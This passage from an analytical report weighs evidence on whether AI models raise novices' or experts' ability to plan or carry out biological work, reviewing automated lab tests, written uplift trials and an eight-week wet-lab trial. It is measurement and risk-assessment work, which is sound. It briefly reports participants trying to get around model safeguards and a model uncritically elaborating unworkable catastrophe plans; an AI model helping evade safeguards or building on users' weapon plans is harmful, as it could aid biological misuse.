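The bottom row is some of the best direct evidence that a single answer can understate what a model can do. A grader who saw only the plan would have given no marks for these decisions, but the agent earned 62% on them once it could work with the readings. The top row shows a smaller error in the opposite direction. Some good plans led to poor results, usually because the agent misread its data or reported it badly. The comparison covers one model, and the decisions missing from the plans may have become obvious as soon as the first data arrived. If so, that would be a reason to give a model data before judging it.

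Wan and Zhu also found that Opus 5.5 passed none of the tasks when it had no budget for experiments. This result is weaker than it looks, because the scoring gives marks for conclusions that rest on evidence from the run, and an agent without experiments was bound to lose many of those marks. They got a more informative result when they asked Opus 5.5 about the same tasks without tools or data, and it could derive the answer to only 2 of the 52.

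Even with feedback, Opus 5.5 failed 21 runs. In 13 of them it stopped with more than a tenth of its budget unused, presumably treating the task as finished. Wan and Zhu doubled the budget for the other 8, and 2 then passed. The most common error was to accept an explanation without running the experiment that could have ruled it out. In one task, a test for sugar in oysters read about 30% too low. The agent checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out as the cause, but never tested the one tiny transfer that was delivering only 70% of the sample. This error resembles the incurable failures described in the previous section.

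### Who observes the result

If agents get their own feedback from software, a person's observations should matter most where results come from the physical world. In a long cyberattack task, the agent would already see most of the error messages an attacker would otherwise relay, so testing without a person would lose less information. For laboratory work, a test without a person would leave out the main source of information.

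The second half of the argument needs some qualification, because models can also get results from instruments. DeepTech describes a test called AI Scientists' Last Exam, which connected seven models to automated laboratories in Sydney and Singapore. The models proposed recipes, mostly for harmless tasks such as mixing solutions to match a target color. Machines carried out the recipes, sensors returned the measurements, and the models tried again, usually for up to 12 rounds. In all, they ran 4,079 real experiments.

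Models did far worse on real equipment than in simulation. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 at optimizing recipes in a simulated laboratory and 16.46 on real equipment. With eight ingredients to balance, none of 54 runs met the strict standard. A developer who relied on the simulated score would have badly overestimated the model, and the same could happen with any simulated laboratory test, including the one in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 96.53 in simulation, about six points above GPT-5.5, but that lead predicts little about performance on real equipment.

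The organizers also made the pipetting drift in some runs without telling the models. The model got back to the target in 12 of the 20 affected runs. Claude retested an old recipe and correctly concluded that something in the system had changed, but it kept combining data from before and after the change and recovered only in the last round. Kimi, a Chinese model, attributed the same kind of inconsistency to noise and never recovered. Gemini, which had been the best at optimizing, failed all three times. Three runs are very few, but this is what one would expect if reaching a target and noticing trouble were separate skills. In that case, a short test of the first skill would rank models wrongly for long projects.

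Either a technician or a camera might have seen the pipette misbehaving. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), an agent had to work out the concentrations of unknown dye mixtures using only overhead camera images as measurements. In another experiment, the shape of a container blocked the eight-channel pipette. Without needing anyone to describe the obstruction, the agent switched to seven channels for mixing and took its samples in two passes.

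These setups are narrow, and people chose the problem and built the apparatus. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey, concludes that automated laboratories automate parts of the experimental loop within a bounded apparatus but are not general scientists that can work unattended. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) finds that the systems that reason most independently still need people to run their physical experiments. Someone without an automated laboratory has to handle the materials and observe the results themselves, and no automated test measures how well they do either.

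But better observation would not prevent every failure. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can follow a correct procedure, obtain a real measurement and still attach an unsupported explanation to it, and that physical feedback does not catch this mistake. Opus 5.5 made much the same mistake with the oysters. It needed a colleague to ask whether the small transfer had been tested, and that kind of help is as useful in software as at a bench. The argument about physical feedback treats the human partner mainly as an observer, but the LabBench hints suggest that the partner's questions can matter just as much.

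## Trials in which people plan or solve problems on paper

Unlike automated tests, paper trials include a person who asks the questions, spots the mistakes and decides when to stop. Participants write a plan, a laboratory protocol or an answer, some with an AI model and some without, and graders score what they wrote. AI users can exchange hundreds of messages with the model, but no participant can try anything out. In such a trial, the student in the milk example could discuss the procedure for two days and never discover that the instrument had the wrong wavelength setting.

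The main trials gave participants from an afternoon to seven weeks. If more time with a model greatly increased uplift, the longest trial should have found the most, but it found none. This is only weak evidence against such an effect, because that trial differed from the others in many ways besides length.

### An afternoon with GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 and internet access, and the other half only internet access. Each person did five research tasks, one for each stage of making a biological weapon, in a supervised session of up to five hours. An outside expert scored the answers for accuracy from 1 to 10 without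 knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert checked the scores.

With GPT-4, experts scored 0.88 points higher on average and students 0.25 points higher. On almost every task, more AI users also reached 8 out of 10, the score that OpenAI treated as a reason for concern. None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI had set a stricter threshold for significance because it was testing many outcomes at once, and by its own account the gain in total accuracy would have passed an ordinary threshold if it had tested nothing else. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that critics objected mainly to this correction. It guards against false alarms, but OpenAI conceded that missing a real danger could do far more harm. With about 25 people in each group, the trial could clearly detect only a very large effect. The lack of significance therefore doesn't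 show that GPT-4 made no difference, and the trial gives weak evidence of a small gain.

OpenAI's trial doesn't establish that experts get more out of AI than students do, because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. Students also spent some of their time trying to get around the safeguards.

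Only 2 of the 100 participants ran out of time, and the median participant finished in about three hours. A longer session would probably have changed little, because most participants had already decided their answers were finished.

### Novices with a choice of models

GPT-4 is now several generations old. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices better models and more time. ("In silico" means on a computer.) Their eight sets of tasks had time limits from an hour and a half to 13 hours. Ten people, mostly with degrees in the arts or social sciences, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did the coding and long design tasks, usually one each, either with AI or without it.

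AI users could choose among several models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and could compare the models' answers. The control group could use the internet with AI search summaries switched off.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the control arm, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy was about 5% in the control arm and just over 17% with AI, a risk ratio of about 3.4 and a risk difference of about 12 percentage points.

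Baseline scores were low partly because of the question format. On several sets, a person had to pick out every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10, with no partial credit. With five statements, blind guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting questions described in the previous section, the control arm got 5% right and AI users got 28%. The gain was large and appeared on seven of the eight sets, but only ten people answered the written questions, so one or two unusually good or bad users could have shifted the result.

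Novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The comparison favors the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30.

The only task on which AI did not help was the one with the longest time limit. Participants had up to 13 hours for a multi-part virology design problem. The control arm averaged 58% and AI users 53%, a difference well within chance for 15 people. Zhang and colleagues suspect AI did not help because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so no one had to search for it. If so, uplift might also shrink in a longer trial, because a control arm with several weeks could find such a paper without AI. But the task had other faults. The instructions left out a section that the grading required, and some models refused to help.

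Refusals seem to have been a minor obstacle elsewhere. In their written comments, almost 90% of AI users gave no sign of trouble getting past safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly limit misuse. Their data cannot support so strong a claim, because people may not mention a difficulty, and a benchmark question may look less suspicious than an open request for help with a weapon. The coding of the comments was also rough, since it recorded refusals by an AI model for 22% of people in the control arm, who had no AI model.

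### Two days to write a protocol

Anthropic removed all safeguards in its trials. Each group in the 2025 trial of weapons acquisition plans described earlier had only 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic hired them through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a more demanding trial in Claude Mythos Preview's system card, the document describing the new model's abilities and risks. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that had already been published. Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 critical points, and an error at any of these would make the whole procedure fail.

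| Group | Size | Days over which people worked | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | – | 4.0 |

People with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the six people in the control arm. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable. If errors at the 18 points were independent, about 15% of protocols would have no critical failure at an average of 1.8, and fewer than 1% at an average of 4.3. Errors probably cluster in the weaker protocols, so the actual shares could be higher.

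Results in this trial can also differ between groups for reasons other than the model. Opus 4.6 users made one more critical error than users of the older Opus 4.5. Both groups had 16 hours, but the Opus 4.6 group's were spread over three days instead of four. The groups also consisted of different people, with only ten in each. Any of these factors could explain a difference of one error.

The same caution applies to a comparison of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 that would otherwise count against short tests. On two automated virology tasks, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, while Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and 0.91. However, people using Mythos Preview made about a third fewer critical errors than people using Opus 4.6. The automated tasks ranked the two models in the same order as the human trial but showed a much smaller gap, at least partly because both models scored near the maximum on the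 second task. When Anthropic skips the human trial and uses automated scores instead, those scores may rank models near the top of a scale correctly but greatly understate the difference between them.

In a second trial, ten biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to develop a scenario for a biological catastrophe. Graders found no plan that was both substantially improved by the model and likely to work, and they considered the results similar to those from earlier models. In several cases, a participant proposed an unworkable idea and the model elaborated on it without questioning the premise. Many more messages might have made such a plan longer without making it workable. Weapons experts, by contrast, consistently produced largely feasible scenarios.

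These results are for a model that Anthropic has since replaced. Later models, up to the one described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, may well do better.

### What the person adds

OpenAI recruited people in 2024 partly because it expected them to get better information from a model by tailoring prompts, correcting mistakes and asking follow-up questions. The newer trials give little support to this assumption, which is common in arguments that short tests understate risk.

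In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI models working alone outscored novices using AI on most question sets. Models alone got 49% right on a test of molecular biology methods, and novices with AI got 25%. On the older LAB-Bench questions, the figures were 61% and 42%. The models answered each question from a single prompt, while novices could ask the AI as many questions as they liked. The single-prompt scores therefore overstated what novices achieved on these questions, although Zhang and colleagues had suggested, in discussing earlier work, that single-turn tests probably understate the risk from extended interaction.

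People who used the models did worse than the models alone. Where an answer counts only if every selection is right, one unnecessary change can make a model's correct answer wrong. About 83% of AI users tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score better. Novices also spread their messages across many models, sending no more than about a third to any one, so part of the gap reflects not knowing which model to trust.

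The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Novices with AI got 28% right, and the best model alone got 21%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that iterative work with a person is particularly useful for open-ended problems. The evidence for that is thin, because the set had 18 questions with one participant each, and the researchers stopped collecting answers early after some participants found the questions posted online.

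Anthropic's protocol trial involved a more open-ended task and more knowledgeable people, and it also found no average gain from adding a person. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it, though it had additional tools in the solo runs. The best protocol from a biologist using the model had two failures, and the best from a solo run had three. A few skilled people may improve on the model, or the difference may only reflect the number of attempts, since the biologists made 12 and the model alone made 5.

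These results are partly reassuring for a developer making an inability argument, because on a self-contained question, a model seems at least as likely to succeed in a well-run automated test as when a novice uses it. But the measured uplift is lower than a novice could have gotten by copying the model's answer. If people learn when to defer to the model, uplift on such tasks could rise even if models don't improve.

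With a self-contained question, all the facts are also in the prompt or on the internet, so the person can add only judgment, which novices mostly lack. Anthropic saw a related problem when more than a dozen specialists questioned Mythos Preview. Several found the model most helpful in the areas they knew least about, but one warned that this might be because people struggle to recognize errors outside their own field, which is where novices are working throughout.

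### Seven weeks with the models of 2023

RAND, a US research organization, ran by far the longest paper trial. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how 12 main teams of three researchers played attackers in four fictional scenarios. Most teams combined experience in strategy, biology and AI. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot, one of two unnamed models available in the summer of 2023. Teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

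Eight experts scored each plan from 1 to 9, four of them for its biology and four for its practical feasibility. They then met for two days to discuss their disagreements and gave final scores. Mouton and colleagues combined the two kinds of score with a geometric mean, so that good logistics could not make up for unworkable biology.

Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. The difference of 0.22 points had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. No plan was close to satisfactory.

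With 12 teams, the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the individual scores, runs from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. The upper end is close to the 0.88 points that OpenAI found for experts. OpenAI reported a mild uplift and RAND reported none, but both results are compatible with the same small benefit. This comparison is loose because the studies used different scales and tasks.

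The teams' accounts help explain why seven weeks with a chatbot made so little difference. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to ordinary web searches. The other was more forthcoming, but several users could apparently tell that they should not trust it, and checking its answers used up the time it might have saved. One team reported that more time with it meant more fact-checking, and another said the chatbot had "maybe slowed us down".

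Differences between teams mattered more than access to AI. Scores among the 12 main teams ranged from 1.98 to 5.11. Two other teams with little knowledge of biology or AI had chatbots but finished last and third from last among all 15. A team of experienced chatbot users scored highest, at 5.24. But it joined late, and only four experts scored its plan, without the group discussion that lowered other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Its biology score also came mainly from careful reading of scientific papers, not from the chatbot.

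### Whether more time brought more uplift

In order of the time allowed, the trials show no steady rise in uplift.

| Trial | Time allowed | Participants | AI models and refusals | Result compared with the control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | One session of up to 5 hours | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4; refusals removed for experts only | 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 for students, on a 10-point scale; not significant |
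| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | 57 novices | Several 2025 models with ordinary safeguards | About 17% right instead of 5%; no gain on the 13-hour task |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Up to 2 days | Groups of 8 to 10 | Claude Opus 4, safeguards removed | 63% of marks instead of 25% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 16 hours over 3 days | 12 biologists with AI, 6 without | Mythos Preview, safeguards removed | Significantly better protocols |
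| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 7 weeks, up to 80 hours per person | 12 teams of three | Two 2023 models, one of which often refused | 0.22 points lower on a 9-point scale; not significant |

The results form a clearer pattern when sorted by the age of the models, with little or no measurable uplift from 2023 models and a good deal from those of 2025 and 2026. Anthropic presents its 2025 results as an update to RAND's for this reason. Better models are the most likely explanation, but the methods also differed. Anthropic removed refusals, tested individuals instead of teams, and gave marks for each part of a plan, whereas RAND's experts judged whether the whole plan could work. A half-correct plan would therefore score reasonably well under Anthropic's method but poorly under RAND's.

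OpenAI's experts used a 2023 model that rarely refused, and their gain was still small, which suggests that refusals alone do not explain the weak early results. But those experts spent about three hours on their tasks, so we cannot know what they would have done with two days. None of the five trials randomly assigned people to shorter and longer periods with the same model, the same task and the same grading.

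Some evidence suggests that AI users gain more from extra time on a single task than people working without AI. Zhang and colleagues asked participants for their best answer every 30 minutes. On most sets of tasks, AI users' scores kept improving while the control arm's stayed roughly flat. This matches the bottom row of the invented table at the start of this discussion, where time raises uplift as well as absolute success. Because both groups were in the same study, a change of model or grading method cannot explain the difference.

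This evidence covers hours rather than weeks, though, and on the 13-hour task AI users' scores fell slightly over time. The gains could also come from slow reading and repeated questions that a faster user would get through in a few minutes. A novice who takes three hours to get what one well-written prompt could have produced does benefit from the extra time, but a test using a single prompt would already have captured that help.

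### Plans that nobody tries

Extra time on paper also differs from extra time at a bench. A person drafting a plan can ask a model to criticize it, compare two models or look for a contradicting source. These checks correct some mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that major error correction was more common in AI users' responses, by an estimated 37 percentage points, although the confidence interval ran from 6 to 67. But the checks all draw on what people have already written down, so they cannot reveal that a particular instrument is faulty or that a supposedly routine step has just failed.

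In terms of the earlier formula, people in a paper trial can make many attempts at a draft but have a low chance of noticing a failure. Anthropic's biologists had a strong model, scientific training and 16 hours, but they still submitted protocols with several fatal errors, presumably without knowing it. Most of OpenAI's participants stopped early, even though very few answers earned 9 or 10 points on any task except idea generation.

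Some of those errors would show up the first time someone tried the plan. How much this would help depends on the error, and paper scores don't always show it. In OpenAI's grading, anyone who missed an early step got no credit for the later steps that depended on it, so, as Walsh points out, a person who made one early mistake and got everything else right could score about the same as a person who got nothing right. In a lab, the first person might discover the mistake, ask the model about it and be nearly finished, well ahead of the second.

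A plan may also work less well in practice than its score suggests. Anthropic stresses that there would be a large gap between writing even a protocol with full marks and carrying it out, because the work is difficult even for experts. Materials may be unavailable, and a correct instruction may require tacit knowledge that the reader lacks. Paper trials can therefore overstate what a person could do with the plan as written, even if they understate what that person would achieve after several corrected failures.

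RAND's seven-week trial is weak evidence against gains from feedback for the same reason. Its teams had far more time to read and argue than participants in the other trials, but they gained no new evidence from the physical world.

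## Laboratory trials of novices working with AI

Very few studies have let novices try an AI model's advice at a laboratory bench, see what happened and ask again. Most were short or had ten or fewer participants. The main exception is an eight-week trial with 153 people that the research nonprofit Active Site ran in summer 2025. A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center, shows some of the difficulties of such trials.

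### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, while the other five could use only the internet. Everyone attempted the same routine three-day procedure, in which harmless bacteria take up a gene and produce a protein. They could try twice, and an expert gave brief guidance to anyone who got stuck.

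| | With AI | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Made the right protein, according to a laboratory test | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The AI group's success rate was 40 percentage points higher than the control group's after one attempt and 20 points higher after two. The risk ratio fell from 3.0 to 1.3, as expected from the earlier formula when both groups can retry. But one person's result changes a group's success rate by 20 points, and the experts' guidance may have helped the control group more because more of its members had failed the first time. The result is consistent with either a real benefit from AI or no benefit.

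The practical lessons are more useful than the scores. So many people in the control arm could finish the task that AI had little room to make a difference. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest adding obstacles that people without AI would find hard to diagnose, such as mislabeled samples, though obstacles chosen for that reason could exaggerate uplift. They also recommend splitting a procedure into segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next.

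The researchers also learned a lot from watching the volunteers. In an early version of the study, volunteers used a model with video and voice, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. Nobody would have found this error by writing a plan at a desk. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the problem, but volunteers then complained that its long answers slowed them down.

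Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should focus on describing how people use AI, because people and tasks vary too much for formal tests of statistical significance. Active Site tried to run a trial large enough for such tests.

### Eight weeks at the bench

Active Site's participants were mostly undergraduates, half of them in biology-related fields, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total.

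*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the paper on the trial, describes five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants began with pipetting (measuring out tiny volumes of liquid). The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping cells alive and multiplying), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA to match a design) and virus production. The last was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Active Site chose materials that were harmless both individually and together.

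Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. They had to find a procedure, work out how to use the equipment, and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. They could make as many attempts as they liked. In the cloning task, they could send samples for sequencing and get results within a day, which people in the AI group could then share with the model. The trial fully qualifies as extended collaboration because participants did weeks of physical work and got real feedback.

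The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, in versions without safety classifiers. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before random assignment. Active Site blocked AI tools, including AI search summaries, on the control group's devices. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 people in the control group reported occasional AI use, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

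Participants knew which group they were in, but the scorers did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together. Success depended on measurements such as the share of living cells, so personal judgment had little effect on the results.

### What the participants achieved

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people with AI managed it, and five without.

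| Outcome | With AI | Control arm | Risk difference | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 points | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 4.2 points | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 points | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | −2.8 points | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
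| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 6.3 points | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 3.8 points | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

No difference in the table is statistically significant, but for the core tasks this is only weak evidence against small effects. If one more person with AI had finished and one fewer without, the risk ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79. The confidence interval for the risk difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better, and a 7-point gain would have doubled the control arm's success rate.

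Cell culture came closest to a clear result (P = 0.059). The test was one-sided, so it could detect only an advantage with AI. A two-sided test, which also allows for a disadvantage, would roughly double the P value. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% with AI against 62.5% without (P = 0.025). That comparison leaves out people who quit, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks, so it is suggestive at best.

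AI users also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average (confidence interval: one to eleven days). This average counts people who never succeeded as taking the whole study period, so the difference partly reflects AI users' higher success rate. The typical successful AI user needed three attempts, compared with four in the control arm.

### Getting further without finishing more often

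The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them, all except the last step of molecular cloning. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the figure as 16 of 17, and 17 matches the number of steps in the three core tasks.

The steps are not independent evidence, so a lead at 21 of them is far less decisive than it sounds. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a group with more people completing the first step tends to stay ahead. The earliest steps required only starting a task or requesting materials, even the wrong ones. Using a statistical model that compares how far people got in each task, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

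The lead on steps is compatible with the lack of one on completion, partly because many people reached the early and middle steps but only nine of the 153 finished. The step counts are large enough to reveal a modest effect, while nine completions are too few.

Participants also struggled with cloning. A participant reached the registered milestone for this task by making at least one piece of DNA with few errors, and succeeded by making two with none. With AI, 22 people reached the milestone and 12 of them succeeded. In the control arm, 18 reached it and 14 succeeded. These counts are consistent with at least two explanations. AI may not have helped participants after the milestone, or may even have hindered them. Or AI may have helped weaker participants reach the milestone, but they then couldn't complete the task.

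That bottleneck also limited the main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks. Of the 14 AI users who produced the virus, only 4 had also succeeded at cloning, compared with 5 of 9 in the control arm. AI could therefore help more people with one core task without changing the number who completed all three.

These figures also show a weakness in the formula used earlier, which multiplies the chances of success at each step as though they were unrelated. Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had finished the core tasks. If success at those two tasks were unrelated, about two people in each group would have finished. Four and five actually did, because the same people tended to succeed at both. In cell culture, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal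 reasoning had about 1.9 times the odds of success, and people with AI had about 1.8 times the odds of those without it.

### Planned and unplanned analyses

Researchers who choose their analyses after seeing the data can unintentionally pick the ones that look most interesting. Registering a plan in advance guards against this. Active Site registered its main outcome before the trial began. It also registered the milestones. During the trial, before the analysts knew who was in which group, it registered a detailed statistical plan that covered success on each task and the time people took. After the trial, the researchers lowered the threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level, again without knowing the groups, because they had supplied too little material for the original target to be realistic.

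The registered results are a null finding on the core tasks, nonsignificant differences on single tasks and faster success at cell culture. AI users reached the milestone more often in three of the four main tasks, but none of these differences was significant. In the fourth, virus production, ten people in each group reached it.

Because so few participants had finished, the researchers built a statistical model after the fact to combine all five tasks. It estimates that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, which is the figure people quote most often in favor of AI. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the credible interval), and an 85.5% chance that AI gives any benefit. Both this analysis and the 22-step comparison were exploratory.

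Other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates, but the model used only five tasks, one of which was the pipetting warm-up. Its estimate for the three core tasks is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That is higher than the observed ratio of 0.79 because the model also uses results from the other tasks. Cubing 1.42 to conclude that AI nearly triples the chance of completing three tasks would be a mistake.

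Overall, the evidence favors a modest benefit from AI on individual tasks, but it is still possible that there is none. The data are hard to reconcile with an average benefit large enough to turn most novices into competent laboratory workers.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the three groups' predictions.

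| Median forecast for the three core tasks | With AI | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. Virologists had the most relevant experience and were the furthest off, perhaps because experts forget how hard their routine work is for a beginner. The comparison is noisy, though, because there were only 17 virologists.

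The trial's results are inconsistent with the forecast of how many more novices would succeed with AI, but they do not rule out the predicted relative advantage. The overall median forecasts imply a gain of 15 percentage points, well above the trial's confidence interval, which ends at about 7. They also imply a risk ratio of 2.25, which lies inside the interval for the ratio. The forecasters' largest error was overestimating the absolute success rate with AI by a factor of five.

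When 65 of the forecasters saw the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a catastrophic human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. Such an outbreak, which could come from a laboratory accident, had to kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a hypothetical later trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median was 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore roughly double the original estimate of 0.3%, presumably because laboratory skill is only part of what an attacker needs.

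### What the trial says about short tests

In terms of absolute success, the comparison with single-shot tests counts against the worry that short tests understate the danger. A few months after o3 outscored nearly all the expert virologists on troubleshooting questions, novices had weeks to experiment with help from o3 and similar models, and about 1 in 20 finished the core tasks. Anyone who had used the test score to predict what novices could do would have greatly overestimated the danger.

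Time still mattered a great deal within the trial. About half of the AI users had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, and 69% had by the end. A four-week trial would have missed at least a quarter of the eventual successes. Some of the wait was for the cells to grow, but the multiple attempts show that people were also recovering from failure.

Results from the two easiest tasks differ on whether weeks of feedback increase uplift. In pipetting, the typical AI user succeeded on day 2 and the typical person in the control arm on day 3, after more attempts. By the end, the groups were only 4 points apart. A two-day trial would probably have found a larger gap and so overstated uplift on this task. In cell culture, the control arm was still behind after eight weeks. The formula predicts both patterns, because retries close the gap sooner on easier tasks.

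The control arm's success also shows how much people can learn from failure without AI. More than half of its members mastered cell culture using only the internet and repeated practice, though the researchers had expected the need for tacit knowledge to make this difficult.

Uplift in the laboratory was smaller than the written trials might suggest. Zhang and colleagues tested novices with models of roughly the same generation and reported a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy on written questions, apparently measured as an odds ratio. Their study differed from Active Site's trial in physical work, time and type of task, so the drop cannot be attributed to time. Active Site's trial cannot isolate the effect of time either, because all its participants had the same eight weeks.

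The trial provides no evidence about whether short tests rank models correctly. Participants switched between models as they pleased, so researchers cannot attribute a success to any one model. To compare models, they would have to assign each participant to a single model.

### How the setting differed from real misuse

The work in the trial was easier than in a real project. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, so nobody had to acquire anything or set up a workspace. It also separated the tasks, so people who failed at cloning could still attempt virus production using DNA that Active Site provided. In a real project, an unnoticed mistake in one stage would spoil the next. Passing all three core tasks therefore did not show that a person could join them together, and the researchers warn against concluding that participants could run a complete project on their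 own.

Other features of the trial made the task harder. Participants could not study or use their assigned tools outside the sessions, so the eight weeks amounted to about four weeks of full-time work. They could read online forums but not post questions, and could not ask another person for technical help. Outside the trial, someone determined to succeed could work longer hours, practice asking better questions and continue past the eighth week. The restrictions applied to both groups, so lifting them would probably raise success rates in both, but the effect on uplift is uncertain.

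These differences do not fully offset one another, and they matter more for some threats than for others. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post for METR (2026) that the trial directly addresses only whether novices can use AI to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do. It did not test experienced scientists or teams trying to design something new. Righetti expects trials of those groups to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define. Yet the current argument over Anthropic's most capable models is about the help they could give to those groups.

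The most serious limitation of these trials is the age of the models they tested. No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. The simulated laboratory project in Turner's account of the GPT-6.2 system card had no human participants, so it cannot substitute for such a trial. Righetti proposes repeating novice trials about every six months, and Active Site has said it intends to repeat its own.

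Forecasters who knew the 2025 results expected 7% of AI users to complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI models' scores on standard tests have exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations, which is a reason not to rely heavily on these forecasts. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) argue from the participants' chat records that newer models could produce greater uplift, because some of the failures came from wrong advice rather than poor manual skill.

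## What the laboratory trial's chat records and notebooks show

Active Site kept its participants' AI conversations, search histories and laboratory notebooks. These records help explain why so few people finished and help show whether weeks of feedback corrected the models' mistakes.

### How people used the models

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. That comes to about 850 prompts each over the 37 sessions a typical participant attended. Use ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process).

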